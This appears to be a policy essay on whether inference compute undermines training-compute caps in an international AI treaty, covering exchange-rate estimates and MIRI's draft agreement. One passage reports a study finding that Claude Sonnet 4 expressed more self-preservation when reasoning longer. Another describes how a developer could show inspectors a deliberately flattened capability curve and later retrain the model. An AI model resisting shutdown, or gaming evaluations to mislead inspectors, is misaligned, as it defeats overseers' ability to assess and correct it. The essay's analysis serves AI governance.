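1. Choose tasks that resemble the danger, such as AI research or breaking into networks, and include some that nobody can check automatically. Their difficulty should vary. Hariri and colleagues note that extra compute makes little difference if the tasks are too easy, and that the curve also stays flat if they are all too hard. ARC-AGI-3 now has the first problem, since GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100% on it, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).
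2. Write down the whole system under test, including the prompts, the software around the model, the checker and the rule for stopping.
3. Run each method at several budgets, a factor of ten apart. Caparelli Piochi proposes testing dangerous capabilities at the largest budget that the deployed service allows. Under a cap the test should go further, because someone with a stolen or open-weight model can ignore the service's limits.
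4. Count all the compute in FLOP, including the text the model reads, the answers it discards and the work of the checker. Some ways of choosing an answer compare each one with all the others, so their cost grows with the square of the number of answers.
5. Tune the methods on one set of problems and score them on another, as Snell and colleagues did.
6. Take the best score at each cost and join the points, the procedure that *SETS* (2025) sets out for drawing a scaling curve.

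Researchers have found ways to measure this with less compute. *LLM Complexity* (2026) uses one long piece of reasoning for each problem, cuts it off at budgets from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, and has the model answer from what it has so far. This removes random variation between separate runs, although a model that knew its budget in advance might have paced itself differently. For sampling, Brown and colleagues generated a large set of answers once and used it to calculate the score for every smaller number of tries. If C of N answers to a problem are right, the chance that a random group of k answers includes a right one is one minus the fraction of all groups of k that contain only wrong answers.

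With the example model, 1,000 ordinary answers to each of 500 problems would take 10^21 FLOP. That is 0.01% of the training cap, and the example service uses that much in 43 seconds. Dollar prices would be easier to collect than FLOP counts, but they change for reasons other than compute. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens are priced 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, which shifts a curve of capability against dollars even if the compute per token stays the same.

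Testing a model with 1,000 tries per problem can miss capabilities that more tries would reveal. If none of the 1,000 answers is right, the chance of success per try could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even if the chance were only one in 100,000, an operator who made a million tries with a perfect checker would succeed 99.995% of the time. Testing 500 problems at a million tries each would take 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the cap and half a day of the service's computing power. A state could run that test on a few models a year, but probably not on every release.

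Testers may also use the wrong tools. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two setups came from the software around the model, which anyone can improve after the treaty is signed without changing the parameters. Any measured curve is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

Developers can also affect the curve, on purpose or not. *Budget Internalization* (2026) examines models trained by rewarding right answers within a fixed token limit. These models improved within that limit but gained less from larger budgets, and in some cases a larger budget didn't bring them back to the level of the model they started from. Under a treaty, a developer could train a model this way, show inspectors a flat curve, and later retrain it without the limit. Testing the version from before this training, as well as the finished model, would catch some of this.

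A score also doesn't measure how a model behaves while it works. When Gema and colleagues asked models about self-preservation, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more of it when it reasoned for longer. Testers who run a model at large budgets only on mathematics and code would miss this kind of change.

The results also go out of date quickly. In December 2025, the top score by a commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 was 37.6%, at $2.20 a task (ARC Prize, 2025). About half a year later, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 62.2% at $1.68 a task on its lowest setting. GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, matched GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both new models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. A training cap would slow only part of that progress, so a treaty that relies on a measured curve should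 specify who will measure it again and how soon.

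## Estimating the exchange rate between training and inference

To estimate how much training inference can replace, researchers need to run models with different amounts of training at several inference budgets each and compare runs that reach the same score. Testing only one model at several budgets shows how much extra inference helps that model, but not how much training it replaces. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP needs 25 times as much inference compute to match the score of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The exchange rate is then about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training. A lower rate weakens a training cap, because developers need less extra inference to make up for the missing training.

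### Estimates from a board game and from published results

The cleanest estimate comes from Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a grid and the first to connect their two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a more general version of the method behind AlphaGo Zero, and rated saved versions of them by playing them against each other. On the 9×9 board, Jones then varied the search during play from 1 position to 512 and compared the combinations of training and search that earned the same rating. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the compute needed during play for a given rating by a factor of about 15, or 1.18 orders of magnitude. This held until the search was down to a single position.

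Jones had thought of compute used during play as much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's eventual explanation was that a search only has to improve the answer in one position, whereas training has to improve play across every position that might come up.

Jones trained all the networks in the same way and so knew exactly how much compute each one took, which nobody can say of today's commercial models. But the largest runs on that board took about 10^17 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the example cap, and the best networks already played perfectly. The result makes a steady exchange rate plausible, but I wouldn't apply the figure of 15 to language models.

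For language models, most rules of thumb go back to a single study. Villalobos (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, written with David Atkinson for Epoch AI, collected results on several techniques and estimated how much compute each could move between the two stages without changing performance. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists the widest span for each technique, in orders of magnitude. Dividing the inference span by the training span gives a rate:

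| Technique | Training saved, at most | Inference added, at most | Inference per order of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training a larger model on less text | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Tree search in games | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Leaving out pruning (the removal of parameters that matter little) | about 1 | about 1 | 1.0 |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |

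According to the study, each technique saves about one order of magnitude of compute in one stage, either training or inference, and increases compute in the other by somewhat more than one order of magnitude. Combining techniques extends the range of this tradeoff to two or three orders of magnitude. The techniques' individual ranges don't simply add up, because some techniques work in the same way. For example, pruning and training a small model for longer both reduce inference compute by making the model smaller.

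In the last row of the table, where answers are easy to check, the rate is the worst of the five because each tenfold saving in training takes a hundredfold increase in inference. But the exchange continues for much longer, so an operator can usefully use a million times the inference compute and do without 99.9% of the training. These are therefore the tasks where inference can replace the most training, although a drafter who looked only at the rate would conclude that a cap works best on them.

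Ord's figure comes from Villalobos and Atkinson, so it isn't an independent estimate. The October 2025 report equates ten times more inference with 3 to 10 times more pre-training, or 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude, so one order of magnitude of training is worth one to two orders of magnitude of inference. The February essay for Forethought condensed this range into the 0.7 that Ord's illustration assumes. With that value, making up for a tenfold cut in training takes about 27 times the inference. The essay also warned against relying too heavily on such rules of thumb. Ord's later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, cites both Jones and Villalobos for the claim that a hundredfold increase in training is worth roughly a thousandfold increase in inference. That fits Villalobos's figure for repeated sampling, but Jones's factor of 15, applied twice, gives only 225.

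The first reasoning models allow a rough check. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On three tests of science and mathematics, the early reasoning models' gain was equivalent to about ten times the training compute. Ord compared a different pair, two versions of Claude, and found that the reasoning model could use about 30 times as many tokens. Together, these figures suggest that increasing inference compute by about 1.5 orders of magnitude is equivalent to increasing training compute by one. However, part of the gain came from the extra training in how to reason, so inference alone may have contributed less.

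### A comparison of current models

The most recent estimate, from Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), covers commercial and open-weight models from the last few years. Ruiloba Portilla investigated whether extra inference would defeat the purpose of the draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The work was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team proposed the treaty.

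Ruiloba Portilla took the scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis and the training compute from Epoch AI's table of models. The scores covered four tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each test, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. Ruiloba Portilla then repeated this with the runs also sorted by training compute, in bands half an order of magnitude wide from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP.

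Among models from each half-year period, scores levelled off as token use grew. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the best performance still takes both training and inference compute, so training thresholds remain useful.

The exchange rate comes from a single chart, on which Ruiloba Portilla drew a line at a score of 70% on GPQA Diamond and read off how many tokens each group of models needed to reach it. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. The post gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, and repeats the figure in its summary and conclusions. But 1.6 million is only 14.4 times 111,300, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude. A difference of 1.4 would be a factor of 25, which would put the less trained models at 2.8 million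 tokens. The appendix confirms that the 1.4 is supposed to come from these crossing points, so at least one of the published numbers is wrong. Someone may have written a factor of 14 as 1.4 orders of magnitude, though this is a guess. Anyone who wants to put the figure in a treaty should first recalculate it from the script and output table in the project's code repository, which the appendix names.

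The gap between 1.16 and 1.4 is small next to the other uncertainties. Each band of training compute is half an order of magnitude wide, so two groups labelled a factor of ten apart could differ by a factor of 3 to 32. With the token counts as published, the rate for a true tenfold difference could be from 0.8 to 2.3 orders of magnitude. The groups also contain different models from different dates, and newer models tend to score higher with the same number of tokens.

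The exchange rate also depends on whether inference is measured in tokens or FLOP. If the model with ten times the training compute uses the usual three times as much compute per token, 14 times the tokens is only four or five times the FLOP, and the rate falls to about 0.7. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that counting tokens loses precision. The direction of the error matters to a drafter because counting tokens makes the cap look stronger than it is.

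### L-shaped curves

Villalobos and Ruiloba Portilla both describe the trade-off with a chart that has training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis. A line joins all the combinations that reach the same score. The line is roughly L-shaped, whereas a constant exchange rate would make it straight on logarithmic axes. In the bend, a developer can swap one kind of compute for the other. Along the upright arm, the model has so little training that no amount of inference reaches the score, and along the flat arm, more training hardly reduces the inference needed.

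In Ruiloba Portilla's limited data, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models trained with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP to reach the same score on the test of long documents.

The exchange rate applies only to the bend of the curve, where inference can substitute for training. If a cap pushes developers onto the upright arm for some dangerous task, no amount of inference can restore the lost capability, which is what a drafter would want. But the arm moves over time. On most of the tests, the number of tokens at which scores peaked rose from one half-year to the next, so newer models can use more inference before it stops helping. The gain per token showed no consistent trend.

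The L shape also weakens Ord's example, in which 10,000 times the inference makes up for three orders of magnitude of training. Ruiloba Portilla's rate is consistent with the example, since making up for that much training would take about 16,000 times the inference at 1.4 orders of magnitude per order of training, and about 3,000 times at 1.16. But the exchange would have to continue for all three orders without reaching a plateau, and the only technique in Villalobos's table that reaches that far is repeated sampling with checks that take little compute. Ruiloba Portilla's data leave out that technique, since each score comes from a single run of the test.

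### Two models from the same developer

Comparing models from one developer removes some of the noise. OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same date. Epoch AI estimates that the larger model took about nine times as much training compute, but it uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller one. Ruiloba Portilla compared their scores at low and high reasoning effort and calculated how much each model's score rose for a tenfold increase in tokens.

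The larger model scored higher at every budget. On SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, it also gained 5.15 times as much from extra tokens as the smaller model did. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage per token tended to be greater on harder tests.

With a fixed exchange rate, the smaller model could always catch up by using more tokens. On SciCode it falls further behind as both use more, so extra inference is a poor substitute for training there. The slopes support the opposite of one sentence in the post's conclusions, which describes inference as replacing training most effectively on harder, longer tasks. But the slopes rest on only two data points per model, and scores on a test with a few hundred questions can move by a point or two by chance.

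Ruiloba Portilla is less reassuring about inference used to produce training data. Models' parameter counts have fallen by about 42% a year relative to the number that would make best use of their training compute, which makes the models cheaper to run. The cost of running Artificial Analysis's index at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. That figure is fragile, since a weighted average gives a factor of 32,000, or 27 without one group of models that o1 distorts. The text a developer needs for a loop of amplification and distillation is still getting cheaper, although these data can't show whether any developer runs such a loop.

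The post acknowledges that splitting the public runs by training compute, tokens and date leaves too few to show whether the exchange rate is changing. It also notes that the tests lean towards science and easily verified answers, and that the training compute of most closed models is an estimate.

### How a developer would divide its compute

The exchange rate also determines how a developer would split its compute if there were no cap. Epoch AI worked out the rule. Suppose that *b* orders of magnitude of extra training replace *a* orders of magnitude of inference, and that a developer now uses T on training and I on inference over the model's life. It can move along the line of equal performance by a small step t, which changes its total compute to

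T × 10^(bt) + I × 10^(−at)

For a small step, training rises by about 2.3 × b × T × t, and inference falls by about 2.3 × a × I × t. If the saving is larger than the increase, the developer should train more, and if it is smaller, the developer should train less. The total is lowest when the two are equal, so that bT = aI. The share of compute that goes to training is then

T ÷ (T + I) = a ÷ (a + b)

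If a tenfold increase in training compute can replace a tenfold increase in inference compute, the developer should split its compute equally between them. In Epoch AI's example, a developer starts with 1 unit of training and 100 of inference. Using ten times the training and a tenth of the inference gives the same performance for 20 units instead of 101. If one order of magnitude of training replaces two of inference, an exchange rate of 2, two thirds of the compute should go to training. Training's share is 54% at a rate of 1.16 and 58% at 1.4, so the disagreement over Ruiloba Portilla's figure hardly affects the split. The best amounts of training and inference would differ by a factor of ten or more only if the rate were below 0.1 or above 10, and no estimate is close to either.

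The example developer is far from this balance, since a year of answers takes 73 times as much compute as its training run. If the model is in use for one year and the exchange rate is 1.4, the least compute that could give the same answers without the cap is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, with 6.9 × 10^25 for training and 4.9 × 10^25 for inference. That is about a sixth of what the developer uses under the cap. This ideal training run is close to the 10^26 FLOP of recent frontier models, which is somewhat reassuring.

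Epoch AI notes that the rule requires the trade-off between training and inference compute to hold only near the developer's current position, but that the known techniques for making the trade could run out. A developer that had already used every way of saving inference would use far more compute for inference than for training even without a cap, so a lopsided ratio doesn't prove that a cap is binding.

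### What a binding cap does to each answer

Under a cap, the developer can't move towards more training, so it has to move the other way. Each tenfold cut in training raises the compute per answer by the exchange rate, as long as the answers are to stay equally good. An ordinary answer in the example takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP with a cap of 10^25. The table shows what an equally good answer would take under lower caps, and how many the same chips could give in a day instead of a billion:

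| Exchange rate (orders of inference per order of training) | FLOP per answer, cap of 10^24 | FLOP per answer, cap of 10^23 | Answers a day, cap of 10^24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 (token counts corrected for model size) | 1.0 × 10^16 | 5.0 × 10^16 | 200 million |
| 1.0 (even trade) | 2.0 × 10^16 | 2.0 × 10^17 | 100 million |
| 1.16 (Ruiloba Portilla's token counts) | 2.9 × 10^16 | 4.1 × 10^17 | 70 million |
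| 1.4 (Ruiloba Portilla's text) | 5.0 × 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^18 | 40 million |
| 2.0 (cheap checks, or the top of Ord's range) | 2.0 × 10^17 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 10 million |

To keep giving a billion answers a day under the 10^24 cap, the service would need 3.4 million H100-equivalents at an exchange rate of 1.16 and 5.9 million at 1.4. That is a fifth to a third of all the AI chips in the world. A lower cap would in practice shrink the service or make its answers worse.

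Where extra inference can make up for less training, a tenfold cut in training compute would hardly hinder someone with a single dangerous question. At an exchange rate of 1.4, making up for the cut takes 5 × 10^16 FLOP of inference, which one H100 running at 10% of its peak speed performs in under nine minutes.

A cap also changes what a developer gains from buying more chips. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* assumes that doubling the inference compute for a given model doubles output, and that dividing training compute by any factor x while multiplying inference compute by x^c leaves output the same. Output is therefore proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute and c is the exchange rate. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, a developer that doubles both training and inference compute gets four times the output, because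 it runs twice as many copies and each is twice as efficient. Under a binding cap T can't grow, so doubling inference compute only doubles output, and the developer's total output grows more slowly.

### Why a treaty shouldn't rely on one number

A treaty might be tempted to write in a figure such as 1.4 and calculate everything else from it. The figure would be wrong for most tasks. Villalobos's techniques range from 0.6 to 2, and the gpt-oss models show that extra tokens can close the gap on one test and widen it on another. Snell and colleagues found a similar split among questions from the same benchmark. They compared a small model that used extra inference with a model that had about 14 times the parameters, and gave both the same total compute. If the large model has M times the parameters and trains on the same text, the small one can multiply its inference by

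M + 3 × (M − 1) ÷ R

where R is the number of tokens the model writes over its life divided by the number it trained on. With M at 14, that is about 258 times the inference when R is 0.16, 63 times when R is 0.79, and 16 times when R is 22. Extra inference tended to win on easy and medium questions and where the model had few tokens to write. On the hardest questions, or with heavy use, the larger model was often the better investment.

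The formula also gives very different results for different users of the same model. The example model was trained on about 1.7 × 10^13 tokens and writes about 220 times as many in a year, so the whole service could use only 14 times the inference per answer before a larger model became the better choice. A group that needs a million answers could use about 65,000 times the inference per answer.

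Any exchange rate also holds only over a limited range. Most of the spans in Villalobos's table end at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, and the rate near the end of each span is worse than its average. Applying a rate measured between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP across three orders of magnitude, as the lower rows of a treaty annex might do, would go well beyond the evidence.

The training figures behind the rate are a separate weakness. If the true gap between Ruiloba Portilla's two groups were 20-fold instead of 10-fold, the token counts would give a rate of 0.9, and if it were 5-fold, 1.7. A treaty could partly fix this by requiring developers to declare their training compute, so that inspectors could calculate the rate from actual figures.

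The exchange rate would still depend on which kind of training the total contains. Reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for right answers, follows a different rate from pre-training. Ord estimated from the slopes of OpenAI's charts for o1 that a hundredfold increase in inference did as much as a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, so a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is equivalent to about a threefold increase in inference. When reinforcement learning was around 1% of training compute, a tenfold increase in it raised a developer's total training compute by only 9% in Ord's illustration and cut the inference needed by two thirds. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, as xAI's chart for its Grok 4 model suggested, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5 for the same reduction in inference. Two developers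 with the same training total just under a cap could therefore face very different exchange rates.

Epoch AI doubts the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes of the original chart and the slopes were estimated from a handful of points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one comparison at much smaller scale, a newer reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, a common method. Epoch AI adds that extra inference may help more than Ord assumed, because the estimates mostly cover longer reasoning and leave out techniques such as repeated sampling.

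Developers can also design models around the exchange. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked what model a developer should train if it will sample many answers to each question. The usual guide, the Chinchilla rule, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Roberts and colleagues fitted a joint formula for model size, training text and number of samples to 106 small models, and it recommended much smaller models trained on much more text. They also compared actual models with the same training compute and the same inference budget. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters reached 49.9%, while the best model that followed the Chinchilla rule, with 455 million parameters, reached 27.3%. The inference budget allowed 27 samples from the smaller model and two from the larger.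 The small models did better on all eight tasks, and they stayed ahead on the three tasks where the researchers also tried further training.

All of these models had fewer than a billion parameters, and a question counted as solved if any of the tries was right, which assumes a perfect checker. The result may not carry over to models a hundred times larger or to tasks that are hard to check. But it needed no extra training compute, so a training cap would not prevent it. Most existing estimates of the exchange rate come from models built for ordinary use. Under a cap, developers would have a strong reason to build models that get as much as possible from extra inference, so for tasks that are easy to check, the rate would probably be lower than the drafters had measured.

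## Leaving inference uncounted and lowering the training cap to allow for it

A cap on training alone requires the least work from inspectors of the four candidate rules. The drafter estimates how much a model can gain from extra inference, lowers the training cap by that much as a safety margin, and does not limit inference. Nobody has to count tokens, see what customers type or decide what an answer was for.

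The most detailed proposal of this kind is the November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's technical governance team. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposed it again the following May. The agreement is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task, until someone knows how to build it safely.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
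| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Training run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports it beforehand, hands over code and data, uses only techniques on an approved list, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions |
| Post-training run above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Running a model made before the agreement | Allowed, whatever its training compute |

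The draft defines training as anything that changes a model's parameters, so prompting a model, sampling it a thousand times or building an agent around it does not count toward the cap, however much compute it uses.

The last row of the table covers many models. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many of them, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable. Inspectors could still stop people from altering these models very much, which is why the draft has a separate, lower limit on post-training.

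### Why 10^24

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the figures. The team would rather limit what models can do, but developers only learn that after training, when it may be too late, whereas they can estimate compute in advance. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, so the team set the cap well below the compute used for frontier models at the time. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars and uses about a quarter of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025.

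The team didn't think the models of 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense, but it thought they might be close. It also expected the agreement to come into force only after one or two years. The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, so by then a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like a 2025 model trained with 3 to 9 times as much. More recent data suggested an even faster decline.

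The draft sets a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP to keep hobbyists out of the system. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored, need about a week to reach that threshold and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI calls the combination "a gamble" that these amounts are too small for anyone to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts.

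None of this includes an allowance for inference. Scher and colleagues describe the gap below the frontier as a buffer against better algorithms, and MIRI says it is unsure how inference compute affects performance. Scher and colleagues concede that heavy use of inference, which began with OpenAI's o-series models, may be a sign that AI progress is becoming less dependent on large training runs. They thought the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. They left inference unrestricted partly to keep the economic benefits of existing models and partly because controlling it would take more invasive measures. They argue that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking that nobody is using an old one for dangerous work.

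### Working out the margin

A drafter who wants to allow for inference explicitly can use the exchange rate. Let T be the training compute, U the number of times the ordinary inference that an operator can put to good use, and c the exchange rate, in orders of magnitude of inference per order of training. The model then performs like one that had

T × U^(1/c)

Suppose a cap of 10^25 FLOP counts only training, and a model trained at the cap can usefully apply 100 times the inference of an ordinary answer. If c orders of magnitude more inference improve performance as much as one order of magnitude more training, the extra inference is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 100^(1/c). This multiplier is about 27 if c is 1.4 and about 53 if c is 1.16. The cap therefore permits performance like that of a model trained with 2.7 × 10^26 to 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP that gives ordinary answers, which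 is more training compute than recent frontier models have used. To hold performance to the level that 10^25 FLOP of training gives with ordinary answers, the drafter would have to divide the cap by the same multiplier.

| Inference that still helps | Multiplier at a rate of 2.0 | At 1.4 | At 1.16 | Cap that holds performance to the 10^25 level (at 1.4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times the ordinary amount | 3 | 5 | 7 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
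| 100 times | 10 | 27 | 53 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 139 | 386 | 7.2 × 10^22 |
| 10,000 times | 100 | 720 | 2,800 | 1.4 × 10^22 |

The rates in tokens are the right ones to use here, with no correction for model size, because U is a multiple of the number of tokens the capped model itself writes for an ordinary answer.

These multipliers are upper bounds if returns flatten, because the formula assumes that the last tenfold increase in inference helps as much as the first. If a model stops improving after 10 times the ordinary amount, an operator who uses 100 times gets a multiplier of 5 to 7 and wastes the other 90% of the compute. Most of the techniques with measured rates stop helping after one or two orders of magnitude.

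Capability also grows more slowly than the multiplier, so a model that performs as if it had 27 times the training compute is far less than 27 times as good. According to *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), if inference substitutes for training at a steady rate, adding inference brings the same diminishing returns as adding training.

The margin also depends on how the drafter decided which models are dangerous. If testers gave the models ordinary amounts of inference, the full margin applies. If they used the largest inference budgets that still improved results, the scores already include the gains from inference, and a margin would count them twice. Testing at large budgets is better where possible because it doesn't require an exchange rate between training and inference compute, but it only works for capability levels that some existing model has reached.

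The margin that MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP leaves for inference depends on which model it is compared with. Recent frontier models were trained with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap, and a model trained at the cap would need about 200 to 630 times the ordinary inference to match them. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with four times the cap, and matching it would take only five to seven times the ordinary inference.

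### A second threshold for models trained to reason

A single margin treats all models as if they could use heavy inference equally well. Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping the main threshold (10^26 FLOP in its example) and adding a much lower one (10^24 FLOP) for models whose post-training has taught them to benefit from heavy inference.

Ord proposed these as triggers for oversight, but they could also work as caps. The factor of 100 between them is a safety margin that applies only to models that need it. It would compensate for about 630 times the ordinary amount of inference at an exchange rate of 1.4, and about 200 times at 1.16. Developers of weather models or translation systems, which gain little from long reasoning, could still train up to the higher limit.

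Ord prefers this to adding deployment compute to the threshold, because that threshold would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. Ord says the drawbacks of the two-part version are that it is more complicated and draws fewer bright lines.

Separating the two groups is the harder problem. Repeated sampling needs no special post-training, and in Brown and colleagues' experiments it more than tripled the share of software bugs that a model fixed. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that teaching a model to reason can also bring large gains with very little compute. Someone could therefore download a model trained under the higher limit and add the reasoning training afterwards, in a run too small for inspectors to notice. Developers now train most leading language models to reason, so the higher limit would apply mainly to specialised systems. For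 those, an exemption by type of model, like the ones in MIRI's draft, would be simpler.

### Converting inference into training compute

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) identifies four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a legal threshold: fine-tuning, model expansion (adding new parameters to a trained model), reusing an existing model (for instance, by training a smaller one on its outputs), and inference. The paper proposes converting any unusually heavy use of inference into the training compute it replaces and counting that towards the threshold.

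The conversion starts from a normal level of inference, set at about 10^11 FLOP for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. This level grows roughly with the square root of training compute. Using two to three orders of magnitude more inference than normal reduces the training compute needed by about two orders of magnitude, after which most capabilities level off. For mathematics and coding, five to six orders of magnitude more inference reduce it by three to four. These rates come from Villalobos's earlier study, so they don't independently confirm that study.

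In the worked example, a developer uses 10^15 FLOP per request where 10^11 is normal. Pistillo and Villalobos call this an increase of three orders of magnitude and treat it as equivalent to about two orders of magnitude more training compute, so the model counts as having been trained with 10^26 FLOP and crosses the EU's threshold. The increase is actually four orders of magnitude, but an earlier passage uses 10^14 for the same step, so this is probably a slip. It hardly affects the result if, for most capabilities, the gains from extra inference level off at the equivalent of two orders of magnitude of training compute.

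The choice of unit matters more. The normal level is described as compute per request, but 10^11 FLOP is about what a model with 50 billion active parameters uses for a single token. On that definition, almost any answer would be far above normal. The example service's ordinary answer of 2 × 10^15 FLOP is nearly four orders of magnitude above the normal level for its model, so the developer would count as having used 10^27 FLOP, or 100 times the cap, without doing anything unusual. To be workable, the rule would have to define a normal answer as a number of tokens.

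If inference counted toward the cap, the legality of a finished model would depend on how somebody later ran it. A drafter could avoid this by assuming the worst case and lowering the training cap for everyone. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest something similar for reused models. Reuse can cut training compute by up to about ten times, so they would make the threshold ten times lower for those models. If the savings from reuse and inference multiplied, a reused model would need a cap 1,000 times lower, 10^22 instead of 10^25. The savings may overlap, so this is probably too strict for most tasks.

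Pistillo and Villalobos have two doubts about their proposal for inference. Developers may not use this loophole, because heavy inference makes every request more expensive, though that wouldn't deter a group that wanted to ask only one dangerous question. Pistillo and Villalobos also expect the proposal to be hard to enforce for mathematics and coding, where inference saves the most training compute, because regulators would have to monitor models far below the threshold. Hundreds of models had already passed 10^23 FLOP at the time, and more had passed 10^22.

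### Larger models that already exist

Lowering the cap to allow for inference only affects new models. If someone runs an existing model trained with 10^26 FLOP with 100 times the ordinary inference, then by the same formula it performs like a model trained with 2.7 × 10^27 to 5.3 × 10^27 FLOP. A new model at MIRI's cap, with the same extra inference, would perform like one trained with a hundredth of that. Anyone with a hard and dangerous problem would use the old model, and lowering the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 would make no difference to them.

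This approach therefore assumes that existing models are safe even when people run them with a lot of compute. Scher and colleagues accept this. They write that governments would have to control inference as well as training if a model already existed that could cause a catastrophe through inference or substantially automate AI development.

In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for their inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. The July 2026 version of their agreement still describes it as technically sufficient if implemented today. That is harder to accept now that OpenAI's research organisation, for example, uses about three agent-workdays for every human one. This doesn't prove that models have automated the research, but it suggests that their inference is close to speeding up the creation of superintelligence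 significantly, if it isn't doing so already.

A stricter agreement could withdraw the largest closed models, since only a few companies hold the weights, but it could do little about open ones. Each year of delay adds more models of both kinds.

The limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training of old models seems well chosen for its main purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning begins to raise a model's general abilities once it takes about 15% of the original training compute. For any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the limit is less than 10% of that compute.

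The allowance still leaves considerable room for teaching a model to use inference better. For a model the size of the running example's, generating a token and then training on it takes about 8 × 10^11 FLOP, so the allowance would cover around 12 million reasoning attempts of 10,000 tokens each. The draft's wording also applies the limit to each run, so a developer could split a long programme into many runs, and those below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. To prevent this, a treaty would have to add up all the post-training done on a model.

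Old models can also help to train new ones. A developer could use a model from before the agreement to write the training text for a run within the cap, and the new model would gain some of the ability that took far more compute to create. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating any such model whose "teacher" is above the threshold. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors see the training data for runs above 10^22 FLOP, so they would have a chance of recognising the text.

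### Better ways of running the same model

The margin needed grows as people find ways to make more inference useful. At a rate of 1.4, if better checkers and agent software raise the useful amount of inference from 100 to 1,000 times the ordinary amount, the multiplier rises from 27 to 139, and a cap with a margin for 27 would be about five times too high. Developers can also train models to gain more from inference. Roberts and colleagues found that small models trained on unusually large amounts of text gain most from repeated sampling. These models kept their advantage after post-training, although they were harder to fine-tune.

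Better training methods also use up this margin. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a 27-fold margin lasts three years and a 53-fold margin lasts a little over three and a half.

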